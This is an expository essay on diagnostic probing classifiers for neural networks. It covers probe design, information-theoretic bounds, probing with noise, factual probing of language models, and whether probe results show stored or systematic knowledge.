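# What diagnostic probes reveal about internal representations in neural networks

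## What a diagnostic probe is and what its score can mean

A diagnostic probe, also called a diagnostic classifier or probing classifier, is a small model that predicts some property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network. The property may be grammatical (is the subject of this sentence singular or plural?), factual (is this statement true?) or anything else a researcher can label. The researcher trains the probe without changing the network. If the probe then does well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations must carry some information about the property.

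Researchers disagree about how much more a probe's score can show. Some treat a network as a store of knowledge for people to read from, others treat it as an agent that knows things, and others count a property as represented only if the rest of the network uses it. Probes are still among the most widely used tools for analysing activations, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how networks work internally. They also warn that high accuracy does not show that a network depends on what the probe finds.

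### Layers, activations and embeddings

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights that stay fixed after training, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing every negative number with zero), and passes the resulting list to the next stage. The list a layer computes for a particular input, or for one word of that input, is called an activation. An activation can have thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

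An embedding is an activation or word vector that researchers use to represent a word or a sentence. The simplest way to embed a sentence is to average the vectors of its words, which discards word order. An encoder network instead processes the whole sequence and produces one vector for the sentence.

Machine-learning researchers call all of these vectors "representations". Philosophers use the word more narrowly, for an internal state that is about something and can be inaccurate. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that the machine-learning usage has become too loose to identify anything of theoretical interest, since it covers practically every step between input and output.

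### A probing experiment from start to finish

The subject-number task, which is to determine whether the subject of a sentence's main clause is singular or plural, is a good example. It is one of ten tasks that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues built for sentence embeddings in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (2018). The networks they tested are now old, but the procedure has hardly changed.

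The experiment starts with a network already trained for another purpose, here the encoder of an English-to-French translation system. The experimenters freeze its weights, so training the probe does not change the network. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the network as a function f, its activation at layer l for an input x as f_l(x), and the probe as a separate function g that maps f_l(x) to a prediction of the property z.

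For labelled examples, Conneau and colleagues took 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, and labelled them with an automatic parser. No subject noun from the training sentences appears as a subject in the test sentences, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural. The researchers ran every sentence through the frozen encoder to get a vector, then trained the probe to predict the labels of the training sentences from their vectors. The score is the share of test sentences that the probe labels correctly.

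The probe predicted the subject's number from the trained translation encoder with 89.7% accuracy. How high that is depends on what simpler baselines score. Always giving the same answer scores 50.0%. A probe that receives only the average of the word vectors, without an encoder, scores 82.1%. The average is informative because it tracks the majority number in a sentence, which is also the subject's number in 75.9% of the test sentences. An encoder of the same design with random, untrained weights, fed the same word vectors, scores 84.7%. Learning to translate therefore added five points to a score that was already far above chance.

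Errors in the parser's labels also limit how high a probe can score without reproducing those errors. One of the researchers checked 200 of the labels by hand and found 88.0% correct. With a sample of 200, that figure is uncertain by four or five points either way, so 89.7% is best read as at the limit. Another encoder, which had learned to reproduce the same parser's trees, scored 94.4%, and Conneau and colleagues attribute this to its having learned the parser's mistakes.

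The probe itself can take several forms. A linear probe computes, for each possible label, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation plus a constant. A function called softmax then turns these sums into probabilities:

q(z | h) = softmax(Wh + c)

Here h is the activation, and W and c are the probe's weights. With two labels, a linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, labeling vectors on one side "singular" and those on the other "plural". A multi-layer probe adds one or more nonlinear layers before the final sum, which allows curved or broken boundaries. The figures above come from a multi-layer probe, which Conneau and colleagues chose in case the vectors held some properties in a nonlinear form. Researchers have since disagreed about how much computation a probe should be allowed.

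Researchers also use "probing" to mean testing a language model with fill-in-the-blank questions. For example, they enter "The capital of France is" and see which next word the model ranks highest. This method tests behaviour through the network's own output layer, without training a second model or inspecting activations. A right answer therefore shows that the network can use the information for at least that wording. A trained probe's success does not show this, but a trained probe can find information that never reaches the output.

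### Where the method came from

*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) reports that neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity more than a decade before anyone did the same with artificial networks. Functional MRI measures blood-oxygen signals in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Older analyses averaged the signal over a region and looked for a rise or fall. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues instead compared the patterns across voxels for different kinds of pictures. *The PyMVPA BIDS-App*, which reanalyses one participant's scans, lists these as faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes and chairs. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) reports that patterns for faces remained distinguishable even when the analysis excluded the area that researchers regarded as the brain's face module.

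Four years later, Kamitani and Tong used activity in visual cortex to work out which way lines on a screen were tilted. This was surprising because a voxel there contains something like 40,000 neurons with mixed orientation preferences, which one would expect to cancel out. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* explains that some voxels respond slightly more to one orientation, and that a linear classifier can combine these small differences across many voxels.

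Successes like these led many neuroscientists to the stronger conclusion that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence of what the pattern represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. Even for line orientation in primary visual cortex, where the neural code is well understood, there are still several competing explanations of what the classifiers pick up, and some of them have little to do with that code.

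The earliest probing studies of language models that Belinkov identifies are from 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The method spread the next year to researchers with different goals. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) probed image recognition networks, hoping to learn what each layer contributes and to catch faults in training. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

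Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, wanted a finer way to compare sentence embeddings than measuring how well each performed in a larger application. They trained probes with one hidden layer to predict a sentence's length, the words in it and their order. On length, averaged word vectors scored surprisingly well, between 45% and 65% against a baseline of 20.1%. Averaging more vectors tends to produce a shorter vector, so the probe could use the vector's length to predict the sentence's length. On order, the probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words, and predicted which word came first. It still scored 70% with averaged vectors, which don't preserve word order. Without the sentence vector, its accuracy fell by only about three points, because it had been relying mostly on the tendency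 of some English words to precede others.

The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They wanted to find out what procedure a network follows when it processes bracketed sums one symbol at a time. It might work out each bracket separately and store the intermediate results, or it might keep a running total. Partway through 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), just after the 3, the bracket-by-bracket method should hold −1 and the running total should be 6. They trained probes to predict the values each method would produce from the network's activations. The probes were linear because they were meant to read out information and leave the complex computation to the network. Across 5,000 expressions of nine numbers, the predictions correlated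 at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. This is good evidence against the bracket-by-bracket method, but weaker evidence that the network keeps a running total, because the probes did poorly on expressions that branch to the right, where keeping a running total ought to be easy.

Conneau and colleagues wanted tasks simple enough to isolate one property at a time, because applications such as sentiment analysis are so complex that a good result reveals little about what an embedding contains. They took a successful probe to mean that the encoder stores "readable" information. Adi and colleagues inferred that a failed probe means the property is absent, or at least not there in a useful form. Hupkes and colleagues made a stronger claim, taking high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the property. The early papers rarely defined their terms precisely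 enough to distinguish these claims.

### What a probe's loss measures

Information theory gives one of these claims an exact form. Entropy, H, measures how uncertain a quantity is, or how surprising its value will be on average:

H(z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(z | h) is the uncertainty about z that remains once h is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

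I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

Yetman illustrates mutual information with smoke and fire. Seeing whether there is smoke reduces one's uncertainty about whether there is fire, so the two share mutual information. If h and z are independent, their mutual information is zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large network, because nobody knows the true probabilities of each label given each activation. What a researcher does have is the probe's cross-entropy, the quantity that training usually minimises. It is a penalty for misplaced confidence:

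CE = average of −log₂ q(z | h)

where q(z | h) is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 pays 0.15 bits, one that gave it 0.5 pays 1 bit, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 6.6 bits. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities p(z | h) would pay H(z | h) on average. Everyone else pays more:

CE = H(z | h) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

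The added term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So the cross-entropy is at least as large as H(z | h), and it follows that

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − CE

If a property splits the inputs evenly, H(z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the property. They may carry more, which a better probe would find. Accuracy gives a cruder lower bound through Fano's inequality. The 89.7% accuracy on subject number implies at least 0.52 bits out of a possible 1. The inequality applies to the average over all inputs, so the estimate has to come from held-out examples. A flexible probe can memorise its training set and reach zero training loss even if the labels are random.

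The bound runs in one direction only, so a low score can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe failed to extract it. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that no layer can contain more information about the input's label than the layer before it. Yet when Alain and Bengio trained linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 99% on the raw input to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. (Their probes saw a compressed version of each layer, which probably hurt the early ones.) The error fell because the later layers hold the information in a form that a linear probe can pick up. Neuroscientists make the same point when they talk of "decoding from the retina". Ivanova and colleagues note that a strong enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, though nobody thinks that the retina recognises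 objects.

### Two bits and four claims

A very small network can show how widely the possible conclusions differ. Its hidden layer holds two numbers, a and b, each set to 0 or 1 by a separate fair coin toss. The network copies a to its output.

| a | b | Output | Is exactly one of a and b equal to 1? | Linear rule: a + b > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
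| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes (wrong) |

The weakest claim about a property is that it is present, meaning that some function of the activations, however complex, recovers it. In this network, a, b and the property "exactly one of a and b is 1" are all present. Each has 1 bit of mutual information with the hidden layer, the maximum for a yes-or-no property.

Calling a property extractable also claims that a probe can recover it, and the claim must state what kind of probe. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the kind explicit by defining a probe family, the set of functions from which training may choose. A linear probe can recover b perfectly by putting all its weight on b, but it cannot perfectly recover "exactly one". Suppose some rule w₁a + w₂b + c were positive in only the two "yes" cases. Then w₁ + c and w₂ + c would both be positive, and so would their sum, w₁ + w₂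 + 2c. In the two "no" cases, c and w₁ + w₂ + c would both be zero or less, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2c, would be zero or less. This is a contradiction, so a linear rule can get at most three of the four cases right.

A trained linear probe does even worse. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives "yes" and "no" equal probability in every case, so its loss is 1 bit and the bound from the previous section is zero, even though the property is entirely present. A probe with two hidden units can compute the property exactly. If r(x) is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, then r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1) equals 1 in the two "yes" cases and 0 in the others.

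A probe score doesn't show whether the network uses a property. To test that, we can change the hidden layer and see whether the output changes. In the toy network, flipping a flips the output, but flipping b has no effect, so the linear probe for b is perfectly accurate on information the network doesn't use. Real networks may contain a lot of such information; Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A linear probe can also fail on a property that the network does use. If the toy network had more nonlinear layers, they could compute "exactly one" and base the output on it, and a linear probe on the hidden layer would still fail. Barez and colleagues accordingly consider it an improper use of probing to conclude that a property is missing because a probe scored low.

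The strongest claim is that the network represents the property in the philosophers' sense, which implies that it can also misrepresent it. This claim doesn't apply to the toy network as described, because its two numbers aren't about anything. Suppose that a comes from a light sensor and should be 1 when a lamp is on and 0 when it is off, but the sensor errs one time in a hundred. If a is 1 while the lamp is off, the output is what it would be if the lamp were on. Mutual information can't justify the natural description of this as the network misrepresenting the lamp. The errors only lower the mutual information between a and the lamp, to about 0.92 bits if the lamp is on half the time. That figure gives no reason to say that a is about the lamp and sometimes wrong rather than about the sensor's voltage and always right.

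Something besides correlation has to determine what the state is about, and one candidate is function. A rock's warmth and a thermometer's reading both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses this contrast to separate information, which is always true as the paper uses the term, from representation, which may be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises a related difficulty with the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information. For Dretske, a state carries the information that the lamp is on only if the lamp is on, so a theory that equated representing with carrying such information would imply that representations are never false.

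Philosophers who apply these ideas to language models disagree about whether representation requires the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises Harding's 2023 proposal, which requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the network use this information, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman offers four conditions that together suffice for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The possibility of error is not one of these conditions, and the behaviour need not succeed. On Yetman's view, someone who reliably gets lost because they always hold a map of Toronto the wrong way round still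 has a map of Toronto.

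## Representations as stores of knowledge

Many researchers train probes to get information out of a network or to find where the network holds it. They can do this without deciding whether an activation represents anything in the philosophers' sense. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, call this perspective "instrumentative" (here, the store view). It treats a pretrained language model, one already trained on a large body of text, "as a tool to mine or store knowledge", and mainly aims to find good ways to extract that knowledge for other software to use. They contrast it with an "agentive" perspective (here, the agent view), which treats the model as an agent and examines its competences.

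Ravichander and colleagues drew this distinction for whole language models. Klubička and Kelleher (2022) applied it to embeddings in *Probing with Noise*. They describe their work as instrumentative, and embeddings as tools that extract knowledge from text and store it. The change matters because a whole model can answer a question, while an embedding is a list of numbers that researchers must train a probe to read.

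### What a store has to do

A database is useful for looking up a birthplace if the right query reliably returns the right answer. It does not need to understand what a birth is or handle a differently worded query, and it does not matter whether anyone else ever uses the entry. The case for the store view is that a network can meet the same standard, and that for many purposes no higher standard is relevant.

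A network can therefore serve as a store of knowledge without meeting two common demands, that it be systematically competent and that it use the information it holds. Ravichander and colleagues found that BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in words hidden from a text, may name the right category for "a robin" and the wrong one for "robins". Someone who wants a list of birds can ask in the singular. In the toy network with two bits, a probe read b perfectly although the output depended only on a. Under the store view, b counts as stored information just as much as a does. Someone who only wants the information also has no reason to limit the probe's power.

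In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss a related philosophical position that they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models are cultural technologies rather than agents, and they pass on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do. The obvious objection is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human texts that supplied its words and structure. A harder problem, they argue, is that a model can invent a name for something it has just made up and keep using the name for that thing, though no human text ever did so. Beliefs and intentions would explain this more simply than inherited meaning does.

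Such cases count against bibliotechnism, but much less against the store view of probing. Ravichander and colleagues describe ways of approaching a model, and researchers can look things up in a system whether or not it has beliefs.

### Language models as knowledge bases

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early statement of the view that language models store knowledge. A knowledge base holds facts as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). To fill one from text, engineers need a fixed list of relations and a chain of programs that find names, match them to entries and work out how they are related. Petroni and colleagues proposed querying a language model instead. They turned each triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked which word the model ranked first. They defined a model as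 knowing a fact if it fills the gap correctly. This method probes the model without training a classifier.

The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3% of 34,039 facts covering 41 relations. A competing program, which extracted relations from sentences known to state the facts, scored 33.8% with generous help in matching names and 6.1% without it. These figures made language models look like serious rivals to hand-built pipelines, although always giving each relation's most frequent answer already scores 22.0%. BERT's lead over this baseline came largely from some kinds of relation. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", where the baseline scores under 2%, and only 24.3% on many-to-many relations such as "shares border with", where the baseline scores 22.0%.

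Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, since differently worded prompts might have retrieved more facts. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing when a user asks for "is-working-for", even though it contains the fact. They also warned that BERT might not "understand" the sentences it had read, and might only have learned which names tend to occur together.

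*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, describes later work in which BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the question, and in which BERT could guess some answers from shallow cues. Only the guessing is a serious problem for the view that models store knowledge, because a user can avoid the wordings that fail. If a model outputs that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome, and happens to be right, the user has not retrieved a stored fact about that person, and the next such answer may well be wrong.

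### Finding where a vector keeps its information

If an embedding is a store of knowledge, we can ask where in the vector a particular piece of information is. To find out, Klubička and Kelleher destroy one part of the vector at a time and test what a probe can still recover, a method they call probing with noise.

Any vector v has a length and a direction. The length, or norm, is the distance from the origin:

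‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

Dividing a vector v by its length gives a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction. To randomise the direction, Klubička and Kelleher drew a new random vector with the same number of entries and rescaled it to the length of the original. To randomise the length, they kept the direction and rescaled the vector to a length drawn at random from the range found in their data. Randomising both removes all the information in the original vector.

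They applied this to the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues, using two kinds of sentence embedding. One was the average of the word vectors in BERT's last layer, with 768 entries, and the other was the average of GloVe vectors, with 300. GloVe is an older method that gives each word a single vector, based on which words occur near it, so "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. The probe had one hidden layer of 100 units.

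Both the noise and the probe's starting weights are random, so chance could skew the result of a single run. To account for this, Klubička and Kelleher trained and tested the probe 50 times in each condition and computed a 99% confidence interval around each average. They counted two averages as different only if their intervals did not overlap. Their baselines were random predictions and probes trained on random vectors.

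Their score is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. With two labels, it is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing yields .5 and a perfect probe 1. (A generalised version covers tasks with more labels.)

| Embedding | Property | Intact | Length randomised | Direction randomised | Both randomised |
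|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Two neighbouring words swapped | .938 | .937 | .556 | .497 |
| BERT | One word replaced by an odd one | .640 | .640 | .527 | .500 |
| BERT | Subject number | .907 | .908 | .499 | .501 |
| GloVe | Sentence length | .948 | .938 | .548 | .500 |
| GloVe | Two neighbouring words swapped | .502 | .503 | .499 | .500 |

When a probe is trained to detect swapped word pairs from BERT's vectors, removing the vectors' direction lowers its AUC from .938 to .556. The remaining signal must come from the vectors' length, because it disappears when the length is removed too. For subject number, removing the direction alone lowers the AUC from .907 to .499, so the probe detects nothing about number in the length. Klubička and Kelleher conclude that the length of BERT's vectors holds information about swapped words, odd words and the top-level structure of the sentence. Disrupted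 sentences tend to have shorter vectors.

The length of a GloVe sentence vector gives some information about how long the sentence is, which fits the earlier finding of Adi and colleagues that averaging more word vectors produces a shorter vector. Probes detect swapped words only at chance level from GloVe sentence vectors, even when the vectors are intact, because averaging discards word order.

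For BERT, randomising only the vector's length does not measurably reduce the probe's performance on any of the three properties in the table. The length duplicates part of the information about swapped words that the direction contains.

The .556 figure probably also understates how much information that copy contains. Klubička and Kelleher report a correlation of −0.32 between vector length and whether a sentence has swapped words. If lengths are roughly normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a rule based only on length would have an AUC of about .69. The probe did worse because it received 768 entries pointing in a random direction and had to learn to compute the length from them. The scores here, like probe scores generally, are therefore lower bounds on the information present. The chance-level score for subject number is more reliable, because the correlation between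 length and subject number is only 0.01.

The confidence intervals cover only variation between training runs on the same sentences, so they don't measure how the result would vary with other sentences. With 50 runs, they are also narrow enough to detect very small effects. For example, BERT's score for sentence length with the direction randomised is .505, which differs from chance by the overlap rule but would be of little practical use.

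Programs often compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and so ignores any information held only in their length. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) found that length did carry information in GloVe vectors trained on artificial text, which they made by walking through WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories. Given a pair such as "north" and "direction", a probe had to tell which word was the broader category. When the vectors' directions were randomised, leaving only their lengths intact, the probe's score fell from .882 to .662. On ordinary GloVe vectors, trained on web text, it fell from .933 to .500. The ordinary vectors held more information that the probe could read, but none of it in their length, so where a vector stores information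 depends on the training data as well as the embedding method.

### Knowledge that does not reach the output

Fill-in-the-blank questions count only what a model produces, and a store might hold more than that. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure the difference. They first needed a definition of knowledge that applies to a model's outputs and its activations alike. Theirs starts from a question and a set of plausible answers, some correct and some not. Let S be any function that uses the model to score an answer. Then the model's knowledge for that question, relative to S, is

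K = (number of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (number of such pairs)

If K is 1, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. A model's knowledge of a fact is K averaged over all phrasings of the question, though the experiment used only one phrasing to save computation. A model has hidden knowledge if some S that uses its activations gives a clearly higher K than every S that uses only its output probabilities.

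The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and another language model marked them as right or wrong. If the reference answer was missing, the researchers added it. Three scores were based on the model's outputs: the probability that it produces the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that it says "correct" when asked to judge the answer. A fourth score came from a linear probe on the model's activations.

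One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, including "BMW", which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma's probability of producing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three of the eight pairs. Its own judgement of correctness did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

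The probe's K was higher than that of the best output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. If the outputs ranked half the pairs correctly, for example, a probe with a 40% advantage would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which was better at judging answers when asked. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

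This is good evidence that a probe trained on activations can rank answers better than the output-based scores tested here. It is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge by the strict definition, which requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score. The experiment compared the probe with three such scores, none of them trained on labelled answers, while the probe was trained on 2,000 questions. Gekhman and colleagues also say that they did not optimise the prompts.

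Using the same probe to choose the highest-scoring of 1,000 generated answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Running the probe takes little compute, but generating that many answers takes a lot. Using probes to flag false answers is harder, because activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, as Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. Falsehoods based on learned associations therefore produce activations much like those of true answers.

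*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that facts which seem to be available only from a model's internals may come out with the right prompt. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking at activations. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. It counts the fact as known only if the model can also answer four separate questions, two of them reversed so that the original subject becomes the answer. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to know between a quarter and a third of them. The difference was clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages, but could directly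 recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a practical definition of knowledge for language models. Calderon and colleagues use two definitions. Encoding a fact requires only one route to it, which is enough for the store view, while knowing the fact requires every route they tested, which is close to what people expect of an agent.

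### A store needs a reader

A probe may miss information in a network's representations because it cannot decode it. Probes also learn from labelled examples, so some of what a probe appears to find in a network may have come from the probe's own training.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that a probe can predict some facts by learning patterns in its training examples. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on other facts and with no language model behind it, got 24.6% of Petroni and colleagues' facts right, even though knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell you where John Donne was born. It got 62.0% right for manufacturers, because many product names in the training examples include the maker's name, as "Chevrolet Impala" does.

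Zhong and colleagues then examined prompts that researchers had optimised on training facts. Their own method replaced the words around the gap with trained vectors and left the model's weights fixed. It raised BERT's accuracy from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 48.6%, but it also recovered some facts from a copy of BERT with random weights, which had not been trained on any text. To estimate how much of the gain came from BERT's own knowledge, they separated out the facts that models fitted only to the training examples could predict. The trained prompts gained 34 points on those facts and about 9 on the rest, from 24.3% to 33.0%. The trained prompts therefore recovered more of BERT's knowledge, but much of the improvement came from what the prompts had learned from the training facts. The argument that such scores are a lower bound on a model's knowledge fails for any probe trained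 in this way.

The same doubt applies to the Volvo example. Both correct answers repeat the word "Volvo" from the question, and none of the wrong ones do. A probe that had only learned to give higher scores to answers sharing a word with the question would also have ranked all eight pairs correctly.

Those who see representations as stores of knowledge can respond to this objection by controlling what information the probe has beforehand. Gekhman and colleagues' definition excludes any scoring function fitted to the fact being tested. They removed questions that contained the full reference answer, and training questions that also appeared in the test set. They chose relations with many possible answers, since a spouse is harder to guess than a capital city. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing a right answer with a wrong one from the same model.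 If the wrong answers had come from questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to spot unfamiliar questions, which would not help it rank several answers to one question. These measures keep particular facts out of the probe, but it can still learn general habits such as favouring a shared word. Testing the same probe on an untrained network would help to show how much those habits contribute.

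Klubička and Kelleher's design addresses the problem more directly. The same kind of probe trains on the same labels in every condition, so it can always learn whatever the labels alone offer. When both length and direction were randomised, the scores stayed at .5, so the labels alone did not help. The difference between .938 and .497 must come from the vectors. This does not show that the vectors would mean anything without a probe, but the store view does not require that, since Petroni and colleagues' database also returns nothing until someone queries it in the right form.

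Researchers can also limit a probe's contribution to the result by testing a model without a trained probe. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made accuracy worse. Because the cue gives away part of the answer, Sok and colleagues also compared correct beginnings with wrong ones that the model had rated equally probable and that led to the same type of answer. Models continued the correct beginnings with more confidence, which suggests that they had stored something about the answer. Without the cue, they rarely produced the correct beginning because they gave a wrong one a higher probability.

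## The model as an agent that knows

Researchers who take the agent view treat a language model as something with competences, knowledge or beliefs. A probe therefore has to show that the model's ability is systematic, meaning that it holds across contexts and carries over to new items. Teachers apply the same standard to pupils. If a pupil writes that a robin is a bird and then that robins are trees, the teacher will suspect that the pupil memorised the first answer. Someone who only wants a fact from a model can keep rewording the question until the right answer comes back, but this doesn't establish what the model knows.

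### BERT on robins and cars

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether BERT's knowledge of hypernyms is systematic. A hypernym names a broader category, as "bird" does for "robin", and earlier work had found BERT very good at supplying them. The researchers took the 18 nouns from that work, gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___", and checked which of nine category names it ranked highest: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower or vegetable. They then repeated the test with plural nouns and category names ("Robins are ___"). They also built a larger set of 576 single-sense nouns from WordNet.

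| | 18 nouns | 576 nouns |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, singular | 100% | 67.5% |
| BERT, plural | 77.8% | 44.1% |
| BERT, both forms right | 77.8% | 36.6% |
| word2vec, both forms right | 83.3% | 43.8% |
| Always choosing the commonest category | 11.1% | 22.9% |

On the larger set, BERT got the plural right for only 54% of the nouns it had got right in the singular. It made mistakes even with very common words, completing "cars are" with "trees". In a further test on 186 nouns, the researchers replaced each noun with a blank in a sentence from Wikipedia, as in "A ___ perches in its nest", and BERT predicted the right category 73.7% of the time. But it passed all three tests for only 33.3% of these nouns, barely more than the 31.7% expected from always choosing the most common category.

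Word2vec, which like GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, got both forms right more often than BERT did. Its answer was the category with the closest vector. A good measure of word similarity is therefore enough to pass this test, so a high score from BERT would have been weak evidence that it had a concept of birds.

Ravichander and colleagues suspect that BERT had memorised much of what it got right. Its accuracy was 78.3% on noun-category pairs that appear on Wikipedia in the exact form "[noun] is a [category]", and the nouns it got right were somewhat more frequent there than the ones it missed. This suggests memorisation, but pairs that people bother to write out may be easier for other reasons.

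To test whether a probe would work on new words, researchers trained one on BERT's activations for pairs of words, each taken from a Wikipedia sentence. The probe had to decide whether the second word named a category that the first belonged to. The wrong pairs used a similar category, such as another kind of animal, so that the probe could not rely on general relatedness. It scored 92.8% on new nouns with familiar categories, but only 58.5% when the categories were also new, where chance is 50%. A probe on older, context-free word vectors did just as well on the new categories. The researchers concluded that this kind of probe had not found a general "is a kind of" relation in BERT's activations.

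Their wider conclusion is that high probing accuracy doesn't show a systematic competence. They consider systematicity necessary when a model is studied as an agent, because we would like AI agents to reason as people do. A tool only needs to be useful for the task at hand. That preference is a weak argument for requiring systematicity. A better one is that when we say a person knows what birds are, we are predicting how that person will handle questions nobody has asked yet. An ability tied to one sentence frame doesn't support such predictions.

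### Blaming the prompt or the probe

BERT got 30.9% of the 576 nouns right only in the singular, and 7.4% right only in the plural. Patchy knowledge alone would not favour one form so strongly, so the plural question itself may be harder. English speakers seldom follow "cars are" with a bare noun, and more often use a word like "expensive" or "parked". Another of the researchers' controls supports this. Given only the noun and a gap, BERT scored 30.6% in the singular and 39.8% in the plural. Adding "is a" raised the singular score by 37 points, but adding "are" raised the plural score by only four, so "are" apparently did little to signal that a category was needed.

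In *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, Hanna and Mareček (2021) argued that simple prompts can fail to reveal what BERT knows. They tried a range of wordings on 863 nouns from 25 categories and allowed any word in BERT's vocabulary as an answer.

| Prompt | Right category ranked first |
|---|---|
| A robin is a type of ___ | 16.2% |
| A robin is a ___ | 30.3% |
| My favorite ___ is a robin | 35.7% |
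| a ___, such as a robin | 48.3% |
| A robin is a ___. So is a sparrow. | 51.7% |

The robin and the sparrow stand in for whichever nouns were tested. The last prompt was easier because the experimenters chose the second noun from the right category. When a program instead picked a noun with a similar word vector, the score was 41.2%. BERT also often repeated the noun it had been given. With those repetitions removed, the basic prompt scored 38.7% and the best one 57.4%. Hanna and Mareček checked by hand 100 of the answers marked wrong for the "such as" prompt and accepted 35 of them, including "felony" for embezzlement, which would put that prompt's true accuracy at around 66%.

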